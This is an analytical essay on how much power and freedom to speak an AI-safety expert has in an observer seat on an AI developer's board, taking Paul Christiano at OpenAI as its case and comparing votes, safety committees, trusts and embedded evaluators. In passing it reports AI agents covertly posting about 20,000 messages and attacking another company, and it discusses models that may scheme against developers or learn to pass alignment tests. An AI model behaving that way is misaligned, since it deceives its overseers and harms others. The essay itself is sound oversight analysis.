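Paul Christiano has continued to warn the public about AI since joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026, two months after his appointment, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10 per cent and said developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. But he must keep OpenAI's confidential information to himself, even when it would be the best evidence for his warnings.

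### What an expert may and may not say

An observer's confidentiality agreement limits which facts they can disclose but doesn't stop them from giving opinions. It normally exempts anything that is already public or that the observer worked out independently. An observer can therefore criticise a safety policy that the company has published on its website, but can't reveal that an unreleased model failed a test.

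The line is harder to keep to in practice. Suppose an observer reads in a board paper that the next model can disguise its reasoning. A month later, the observer wants to publish an article arguing, from published research alone, that models will soon be able to do this. The company may suspect a leak, so a cautious observer would drop the article, even though they could have published it freely before taking the seat.

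A director's duty of loyalty covers confidential facts too, and to some extent it limits the opinions a director can express, because a public attack on the organisation may harm it. How strict that limit is depends on the organisation's purpose. Christiano owes his duty as a director to the Foundation and its mission, so he can argue that a public warning serves the mission even if OpenAI Group loses customers. He would find it much harder to justify leaking a board paper, because he could take the problem to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) instead.

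As an observer, he presumably also has a contractual duty to OpenAI Group, though the terms of his seat are not public. Resigning would not free him to reveal what he had learned, because duties of confidentiality normally continue after someone leaves the seat.

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even over facts that are already public. It is the most damaging restriction for an expert whose reputation depends on independence. OpenAI has not said whether its directors or observers sign one.

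| What the expert wants to say | Confidentiality agreement | Director's duty of loyalty | Non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry is moving too fast | Allowed | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| The company's published safety policy is too weak | Allowed | Arguable | Forbidden |
| An unpublished test went badly | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "I left because I lost confidence in management" | Allowed, without confidential details | Usually allowed, without confidential details | Forbidden |

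Speaking out can also put an expert's seat at risk when it breaks no rule. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a voting director of OpenAI, co-wrote a research paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sam Altman complained to her about it and, by her account, then tried to push her off the board. An observer with no other position would be easier to remove than a voting director.

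### Do whistleblower laws protect observers?

California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover outside directors or observers. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have protected unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, which might have included some observers.

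SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Zico Kolter should see the reports, because he is entitled to whatever OpenAI Group regularly shares with its board. But if he concluded that the board was ignoring them and told the attorney general, SB 53 would not protect him.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader. It expressly covers members of a company's governing body, including non-executive members, as well as volunteers and the self-employed. It does not mention observers, but the list is not exhaustive, and an unpaid observer might count as a volunteer. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but normally only if they reported the problem first and received no proper response, usually within three months. They can go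 public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as "a risk of irreversible damage".

The directive protects only reports about breaches of certain EU laws. These include the EU's AI Act, but a report about a dangerous decision that breaks no rule would not be protected. An American observer at a Californian company would also have to show that some European country's law applied to them.

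Two US federal rules protect individuals, not just employees. One bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the securities regulator. An observer could rely on this rule if management misled investors about a safety incident. The other, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects a person from liability under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

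Neither rule allows an observer to warn the public, and neither helps if the company is doing something dangerous but legal. An observer's agreement could partly fix this by letting the observer take serious safety concerns to named officials, such as the attorney general, whether or not the company has broken the law.

### What Christiano has said since joining

Christiano published his statement on the day of the announcement, 9 September 2026. He wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In a footnote, he estimated the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and warned that these numbers expressed his beliefs, not the results of a precise model.

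He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they could verify. But he added that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues. Outsiders cannot verify that, and a company hopes to get this kind of reassurance from a respected expert, even one who says he is not endorsing it.

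The version he posted for other AI safety researchers included notes on public communication. Readers took these to mean that he had softened his tone because he was now a director. One suggested imagining what he would have written if he weren't on the board. Another found the statement unusually stark for him and thought the growing danger had affected his tone more than the seat had.

He was blunter in November, when he told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. In the same lectures he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026).

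A week later he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an estimate of about 10 per cent for the coming year, more than double the figure in his September footnote. He also put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year at perhaps one in three if development did not slow (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Other figures from the same month measure different things. He gave "maybe 20 percent" for misaligned AI disrupting ordinary life within a year, which includes collateral damage as well as a takeover (Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). The 50 per cent that Mowshowitz highlights is the chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can (Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

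An outsider might wonder whether Christiano raised his estimate because of something he had read in OpenAI's board papers. He gave public reasons, including the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and those may be enough to explain the change. But when a director changes a forecast, listeners can't tell whether he is relying on public news or confidential information, and some will treat the number as a leak.

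His call for a pause was a direct criticism of what OpenAI does. He argued that developers' security is too weak to stop an adversary from stealing their methods. If a developer's models later became dangerous, it might not dare to slow down, because the thief could carry on. He therefore wanted developers to fix their security, which he thought would take months and possibly a year, before making further progress on algorithms. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also told Patel that governance, which at OpenAI includes his own committee, was probably not mature enough to notice when things began to go wrong.

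In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), the board member said he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but he did not say where anyone stood. Knowing who opposes a pause, and why, would be far more useful to a regulator than another expert's probability of disaster.

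### The agreement he signed when he left OpenAI

For years, Christiano had kept quiet about an agreement that OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign. It barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it or broke it could lose their vested shares, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, was prepared to give up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's wealth to avoid signing. Not signing left him free to criticise OpenAI, though he still had to keep its secrets.

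After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and said it would release former employees from one-sided non-disparagement agreements. By then Christiano, who had left in 2021, was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) listed him among the former employees who might have signed such an agreement and now evaluated AI for governments. It argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate a developer they had promised not to criticise, and encouraged anyone free of such an agreement to say so.

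Christiano first addressed the question publicly in September 2026, when people discussing his new role asked him about it. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and gave a timeline to explain his silence. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none, so OpenAI could not have punished him by cancelling them. He also disagreed with one critic's account of what the agreement meant in law and in practice.

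The exchange mattered because some people's support for Christiano's appointment depended on trusting him to speak up. One commenter, who considers technical work at OpenAI unethical, had called this role defensible because they trusted him to leave and explain why if it went badly. The commenter counted the undisclosed agreement against him, then read his explanation and found it reasonable.

The critics still have a point, because the agreement explains his silence only while it was in force. If OpenAI released him in 2024 along with other former employees, he could have told the public more than two years earlier, while he was working on the government's evaluations. But the episode is weak evidence that he would hide a danger, because failing to mention an old contract is very different from staying silent about a model that might kill people.

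### Do AI companies capture the experts they appoint?

The most serious criticism of the appointment is about how such seats affect the field of AI safety. One critic, who like Christiano had been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including the two of them, to act with less integrity. In this critic's view, AI companies had "captured" much of the field over the past decade, and Christiano was in effect agreeing not to discuss those companies honestly. The critic resigned over this from Constellation, a research community where Christiano's views carry a lot of weight.

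The appointment helps OpenAI's reputation. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation praised Christiano as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI can cite his independence as a sign of good governance for as long as he stays. Capture can also happen without anyone lying, because an expert who likes their colleagues and wants them to keep listening may give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

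Christiano's defenders answered that it makes sense for some experts to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions and argue from within, while others stay independent. They pointed out that he had written much less in public since joining the government, so he had less to lose. One person replied that it was odd for people to accept this choice so calmly. The division of labour works only if enough experts stay outside, and the same person could find no close substitute for Christiano who held similar views and still wrote regularly in public.

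In public appearances in November, he named OpenAI, attacked its security and asked it to stop work that its business depends on. This is strong evidence against the prediction that he would stop criticising AI companies. It is weaker evidence against the worry that he would unconsciously favour OpenAI, because that would show mainly in how he judged particular decisions by its managers, and he has said little about those. Two or three months is also too short to see whether a person's standards have slipped.

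Wilkins makes almost the opposite complaint, that Christiano's warnings are less convincing because he remains on the board of a company building what he warns about. Wilkins suggests that if Christiano believed his own warnings, he would be trying to shut the technology down. But if he left, OpenAI would keep developing AI, and the SSC would lose a member who takes the danger seriously. The complaint is strongest if the committee cannot stop anything important, because he would then be lending OpenAI his reputation and getting little in return.

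### What the government loses

Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the AI Safety Institute and tests AI models for the US government. According to a footnote to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at the Center from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations".

The second part goes beyond OpenAI because someone who reads OpenAI's board papers should not also see confidential test results for Anthropic's or Google's models. A federal criminal law also bars government employees from working on matters that would affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. Testing a competitor's model could be such a matter, because a bad result could make the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group worth more.

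The centre therefore loses Christiano for some of its most important work. He had worked on testing advanced models, including for abilities that matter to national security, and few people have his experience. Other staff can run the tests, but they can no longer ask him whether a developer's explanation of a strange result is plausible. A company that appoints a government evaluator can remove a demanding examiner from evaluations of its own models and its competitors'. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this, but a government that lets its evaluators join developers' boards should expect this effect.

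It is less clear what he can still do. A general standard for testing AI models would apply to OpenAI like every other developer, and the footnote doesn't specify whether that makes it an OpenAI matter. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. Recusal partly addresses that criticism, because he can't take part in official decisions about OpenAI. But he still knows how the government tests models, and OpenAI may find that knowledge useful for good or bad reasons.

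### Is a threat to resign credible if the reasons are secret?

OpenAI's history suggests that people who can't explain their actions lose the argument. When the directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he was back within days. Toner gave her first extensive public account about six months later (Hetzner, 2024), and even then said she could not share every example. These directors had used their votes, so an observer who simply left could expect to have even less effect.

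William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when somebody asked why, so for several months outsiders could only guess what his departure meant. In September, after OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's safety problems.

A made-up example shows how much they could learn from a silent resignation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in a given year that the company has a serious safety problem it refuses to fix. An observer who sees such a problem resigns half the time. An observer who sees none still leaves 10 per cent of the time, because of another job, illness or boredom. If the observer resigns without explanation, the chance that there is a serious problem is:

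(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36 per cent

That is well above 10 per cent, but an innocent explanation remains more likely, and the company will offer one.

The observer can improve on this by promising, when taking the seat, to tell the public if they ever leave for ordinary reasons. Silence then becomes a warning. If nine out of ten observers with ordinary reasons keep the promise, only 1 per cent of those who saw no problem leave silently, and the calculation becomes:

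(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 85 per cent

The observer has not revealed any documents or conversations. A company might still object that this is indirect disclosure, so it would be safer to write the right into the agreement. The simplest version would let a departing observer say whether a disagreement over safety was among the reasons for leaving, without giving details. The agreement would also have to rule out any non-disparagement clause, including one the company proposes when the observer leaves.

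Christiano has not made such a promise in his statement, though he wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". If he left early, many people would conclude that it hadn't. But OpenAI could plausibly say that he was too busy, because he also runs a research organisation and works for the government. Even if everyone interpreted his resignation correctly, they would learn only that something was wrong. Somebody with the power to demand documents, such as California's attorney general, would still have to find out what.

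## Would a vote, a veto or an outside audit serve a safety expert better?

A place on a committee that can block releases would give a safety expert far more power than a lone observer seat. A director's vote gives less power than it appears to when management controls what the board hears. An outside evaluator who can question staff and examine models would usually learn more about the technology than an observer, but an observer can hear the directors discuss money, competitors and launch dates.

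The table shows how each role typically works, though an agreement can change many of the entries.

| Role | Information | Power to stop a decision | Freedom to speak | Legal duties | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone observer | Board papers, minus carve-outs | None | Opinions, but not confidential facts | Those in the contract | The company, unless the contract names somebody else |
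| Director | Nearly all company records, by law | One vote | Loyalty to the company also limits opinions | Fiduciary duty | Shareholders |
| Member of a safety committee with a veto | A director's rights, plus whatever the committee demands before it approves | One vote on a small committee | Same as a director | Fiduciary duty | Usually the full board, which picks the committee |
| Member of a body that appoints directors | Whatever its founding documents grant | None directly, but can help replace directors | Depends on its founding documents | Duty to the body's purpose | At Anthropic, the other members, when a term ends |
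| Outside evaluator | Models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | None | Can publish findings, often after the company has reviewed them | Those in the contract | The company, by ending the contract |

Suppose a company wants to release a model even though it failed a safety test. An observer can object at the board meeting if the board papers include the result. A director can also vote against the release. The committee can refuse permission. A trustee who helps appoint directors can choose more cautious ones, but probably not before the release. An evaluator might discover the failure before the board does and could tell the public about it later, but cannot stop the release.

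### What OpenAI's voting directors could do

The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 is the best test of whether a vote would solve an observer's problems. In a deposition played to jurors in the Musk trial in May 2026, Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, said she was at first cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which was meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she accused Altman of lying and resisting oversight, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

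A director's right to documents did not help McCauley and Helen Toner with ChatGPT's launch, because they didn't know there was anything to ask about.

OpenAI's directors had the power to act on their doubts. Four of the six voted to dismiss Altman, but he was back in five days. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. The employees wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission and was not competent to oversee the company, and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

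The employees reasonably criticized how the directors handled the dismissal, since the board gave the public only a vague reason and warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand. But those mistakes don't show that the board was wrong to say Altman, its chief executive, had misled it. The jury's verdict in 2026 didn't settle whether he had misled the board, because it was based on how long Musk had waited to sue.

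David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. His testimony supports the directors' decision in principle, but Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that their version of events was true.

The letter also asked for two new directors by name. One of them, Bret Taylor, became chair of the board within two days. The employees had no votes on the board, but they had more influence over its membership than the directors who had just voted. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

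*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, offers an explanation. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, who could not vote the directors out, but not from employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". The employees, who owned equity, and Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, could each have crippled OpenAI by leaving. Some employees may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but the pressure would have been the same.

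A safety expert with a vote would have trouble using it against a popular chief executive, even if most of the board agreed, because employees might resign in protest. The vote would be more useful for ordinary decisions, such as whether to fund more testing, because few employees would resign over those.

### A committee that has to approve the release

Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. They think the unusual structures that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI invented are full of conflicts, and that legislation would deal better with the problems that prompted those structures. A company could not abolish a legally required committee when it became inconvenient, as it could a voluntary one, and its competitors would have to follow the same rule.

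The committee's powers matter more than whether the law requires it to exist. If it could only advise, its members would be much like observers, but with a director's legal duties. If it had to approve each release, management would need its consent before earning money from the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has this kind of power.

Choosing the right members is harder. Fan and Nguyen describe how investors in start-ups often acquire most of the votes that elect the board. At NetScaler, one of their examples, a single venture capital firm came to own 60 per cent while the founder was left with 3 per cent. If the same investors choose the safety committee, they can appoint people who will approve almost anything. A law requiring at least one member from outside the company's usual electorate would help, but that member could still lose every vote.

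A committee like this may see a model only after the company has committed money to it, so the expert would do best to have an observer seat on the company's board too. Zico Kolter has roughly this combination of roles at OpenAI. If the company offered only one of the two, the committee seat would be the better choice, because the committee can demand information and an observer cannot block a release.

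### Choosing the directors at Anthropic

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a special class of shares, power over who sits on its board. The Trust exists to further the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. According to *Amoral Drift*, it would elect three of the company's five directors eight months after Anthropic raised $6 billion. Anthropic appeared to have raised that much by the first half of 2024, so the Trust was due to control a majority of the board by 2025.

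Trustees serve one-year terms and elect each other. An expert who became a trustee would not depend on management or investors for reappointment, which is a large advantage over the usual observer. But the other trustees could decline to renew the term of a colleague they found too demanding, and a year is a short time to learn how a company works. When the chapter was written, two of the original five trustees had left and nobody had replaced them.

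It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. The trust agreement isn't public, but Anthropic's legal advisers have written that the company can sue to enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing a dangerous product that made money. An outside safety expert on the Trust would therefore face little legal risk from being too lenient.

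The chapter also compares the Trust with foundations that own companies, an arrangement more common in Europe. Research suggests that these foundations protect a company's mission better when their directors keep some distance from its managers and when the directors think of themselves as its owners. One-year terms help maintain that distance but make a sense of ownership less likely.

The trustees may soon be electing directors of a publicly traded company. By late October Anthropic had filed the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Public shareholders could not outvote the Trust on the directors it elects. But many more employees would own shares they could sell, and the company would worry more about anything that might lower the share price, including a long delay for safety.

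A trustee's power is better suited to correcting a pattern than to stopping one dangerous decision. The Trust could replace directors who ignored safety advice several times in a year, but it could do little if they ignored it once, on the day before a launch. A lone observer might have a better chance of stopping that launch because they would be in the room.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, two AI developers promised outside evaluators much better access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government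 supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced in October that the access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six employees of the nonprofit METR moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

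OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praised the choice of organisations and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced to. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

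Under Apollo's terms, six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They can talk to researchers and use selected unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

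An observer who reads board papers would learn almost none of this. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how the company had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. An evaluator searching the agents' logs might have found them. But none of the published terms mention board meetings, so an evaluator could show that a test was too weak without ever learning that the directors had shortened it to save money.

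### How freely can evaluators publish?

An evaluator's freedom depends heavily on its contract. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published (METR (2026)). Readers can't know whether METR would have written something harsher without that condition.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models were misaligned, that is, pursuing goals their developers did not want. The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the new access began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions.

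METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. The public learned that confidential access had changed METR's judgement, whereas an observer who read the same examples in a board paper could not normally have told anyone.

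METR had better terms for a second review in November, which covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended heavily on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

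Apollo's contract with OpenAI has a similar rule. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This protects the company from rumours, but it weakens evidence from a sole witness who has no documents to prove it.

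### Can evaluators be independent without any power?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its employees are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would force METR to withdraw from such work.

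The comparison with financial auditors is fair, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Gyges draws. METR's October review publicly criticised a company that had the right to suppress it, so close ties did not prevent criticism in that case. Such ties might still affect which questions METR asks, or how it judges a borderline result. His point about authority is harder to answer, because unlike a bank, which cannot ask its government supervisor to leave, a developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

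Outside audits are also limited by what evaluators can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models score on tests of alignment, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that safety standards don't rest on private judgements. This argument applies even more strongly to board observers, because the evidence they see is always private and their judgement normally is too.

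Legislation could solve the problem of authority. In November 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers and impose civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under a discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the draft the strongest of three proposals before Congress. The other two would have independent organisations do the testing.

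Government-backed evaluators would have good information and a way to stop a release, and the company could not dismiss them. But the bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Until then, developers mostly decide how much an evaluator may see. The White House has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which should increase the number of evaluators but won't by itself give them a veto.

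### Arguments for offering only an observer seat

The practical argument for an observer seat is that companies will grant one. A developer that would never give an outsider a veto may let one sit in on board meetings, and an expert who holds out for more power may get nothing. This argument was stronger before autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access to models and staff, so an expert negotiating with either company can reasonably ask for that access in addition to a seat. The argument is still somewhat persuasive for smaller developers that have promised nothing.

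A second advantage is that an observer owes no duty to shareholders and can argue for a costly delay without worrying about investors' returns. But this matters less at public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *Amoral Drift* explains that Delaware courts rarely second-guess how these companies' directors weigh the public interest against profit. A director who honestly voted for a delay after studying the evidence would be unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it. The greater danger is that annoyed shareholders would vote that director out, and an observer avoids removal only if the company can't end the seat.

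An observer can also inform a body that does have power, as Kolter can at OpenAI. Even a committee with a veto still has a use for an observer, because it can only demand information it knows about. This is the most persuasive reason for having an observer, but it doesn't apply to an expert who reports to no such body.

### Credibility without power

Critics object that the seat lets a company use an expert's reputation without giving up any control. Customers, journalists and legislators may see a respected name and assume that somebody is supervising the company. If the company then ignores the expert's advice, outsiders will not know. Gyges makes this complaint about METR, and even says that presenting METR's presence as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A lone observer is more open to this criticism than METR, which at least publishes its findings.

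The best reply is that leaving the seat empty would not give anyone else any power. An expert can also limit how much credibility the developer gains from the appointment by stating publicly that the role is not an endorsement, as Paul Christiano did, and by publishing the terms of the seat so that others can see how little power it carries.

That reply succeeds only if the seat doesn't make stronger oversight less likely. OpenAI's experience is somewhat reassuring. Kolter had been an observer for over a year when Congresswoman Sara Jacobs introduced the SAFE AI outline by saying, "No industry gets to police itself". Evidently his presence had not persuaded her that OpenAI needed no regulator. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a seat might reassure legislators more in a quieter year.

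The objection is strongest when the expert cannot speak about the company or explain why they resigned. It is much weaker if the expert reports to an independent body that can act on what it learns, because the company then gives up some control in return for the reputation it gains.

### Can the company narrow the role?

A developer can also weaken the seat after the expert has accepted it. It might move important discussions to a committee, interpret "highly confidential" more broadly, or let the agreement lapse. The evaluators' experience is a warning. Altman made his promise of employee-like access in public, and about two months later OpenAI began a pilot that many researchers thought did not meet it. Korbak and colleagues had feared in October that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". The limits may have had other causes,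 such as security, but nobody outside the company could make it keep the promise.

Defenders of the seat can answer that a company can shut out directors too, as the Morgans board did with Jason Kalisman. A well-written agreement, such as the memorandum that protects Kolter's seat, is also harder to narrow than a public pledge. The risk of narrowing is therefore more a reason to negotiate better terms, and give someone outside the company the right to enforce them, than to refuse every seat.

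### Terms that would make the seat worth having

The agreement should start by limiting what the company may withhold. The company could exclude the observer to protect legal advice, but only after an outside lawyer had confirmed in writing that this was necessary. It could not use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold safety tests, incident reports, gaps in monitoring or plans for the next large training run. Whenever it withheld something, it would have to tell the observer and describe the subject, much as METR may now disclose that Anthropic removed part of a review. It would also have to supply the facts of any incident in a separate document without the lawyers' advice.

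The observer should be able to speak to any employee without a manager present, and the company should promise not to punish anyone for what they say. Employees need to know exactly what they may share. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The observer's agreement should not copy the condition OpenAI placed on Apollo's interviews, because an observer who has to get the company's confirmation before passing on an employee's warning would alert the managers the warning concerns.

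A written right to be heard would cover the board and all its committees. It should let the observer put safety questions on the agenda, receive papers when the directors do, and have objections recorded in the minutes. The board would have to answer the observer's written recommendations within, say, 14 days, and before any launch they concerned. Otherwise, the directors could approve a launch first and explain afterwards why they had ignored the advice.

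The agreement should also name an outside body to which the observer can report serious concerns in confidence, even if the company has broken no law. A body that can demand documents, such as a state attorney general's office, would be better placed to act than a campaign group, though it would need technical staff to judge the report. The observer would normally report the facts but leave out legal advice, so that the company kept its legal privilege. The company could tell the outside body why it considered a report unjustified, but it could not block the report or sue the observer for making it.

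Finally, only the outside body should be able to remove the observer or choose a successor. If the company suspected the observer of leaking its secrets or trading on them, it could ask the body to suspend the observer pending an investigation, with a decision due within a few days. The body should also require the observer to own no shares in the company and to wait before taking a paid job there. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors, so developers should not find this hard to accept.

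Few companies would agree to everything on this list, and the more of it an expert demands, the less readily they will grant the seat. An expert who has to compromise could accept a wider exception for legal advice, because staff can still supply the facts of an incident. Giving up the outside body would be much worse, because a company that alone decides whether it has kept the agreement, and can dismiss the person who complains, can ignore all the other terms.
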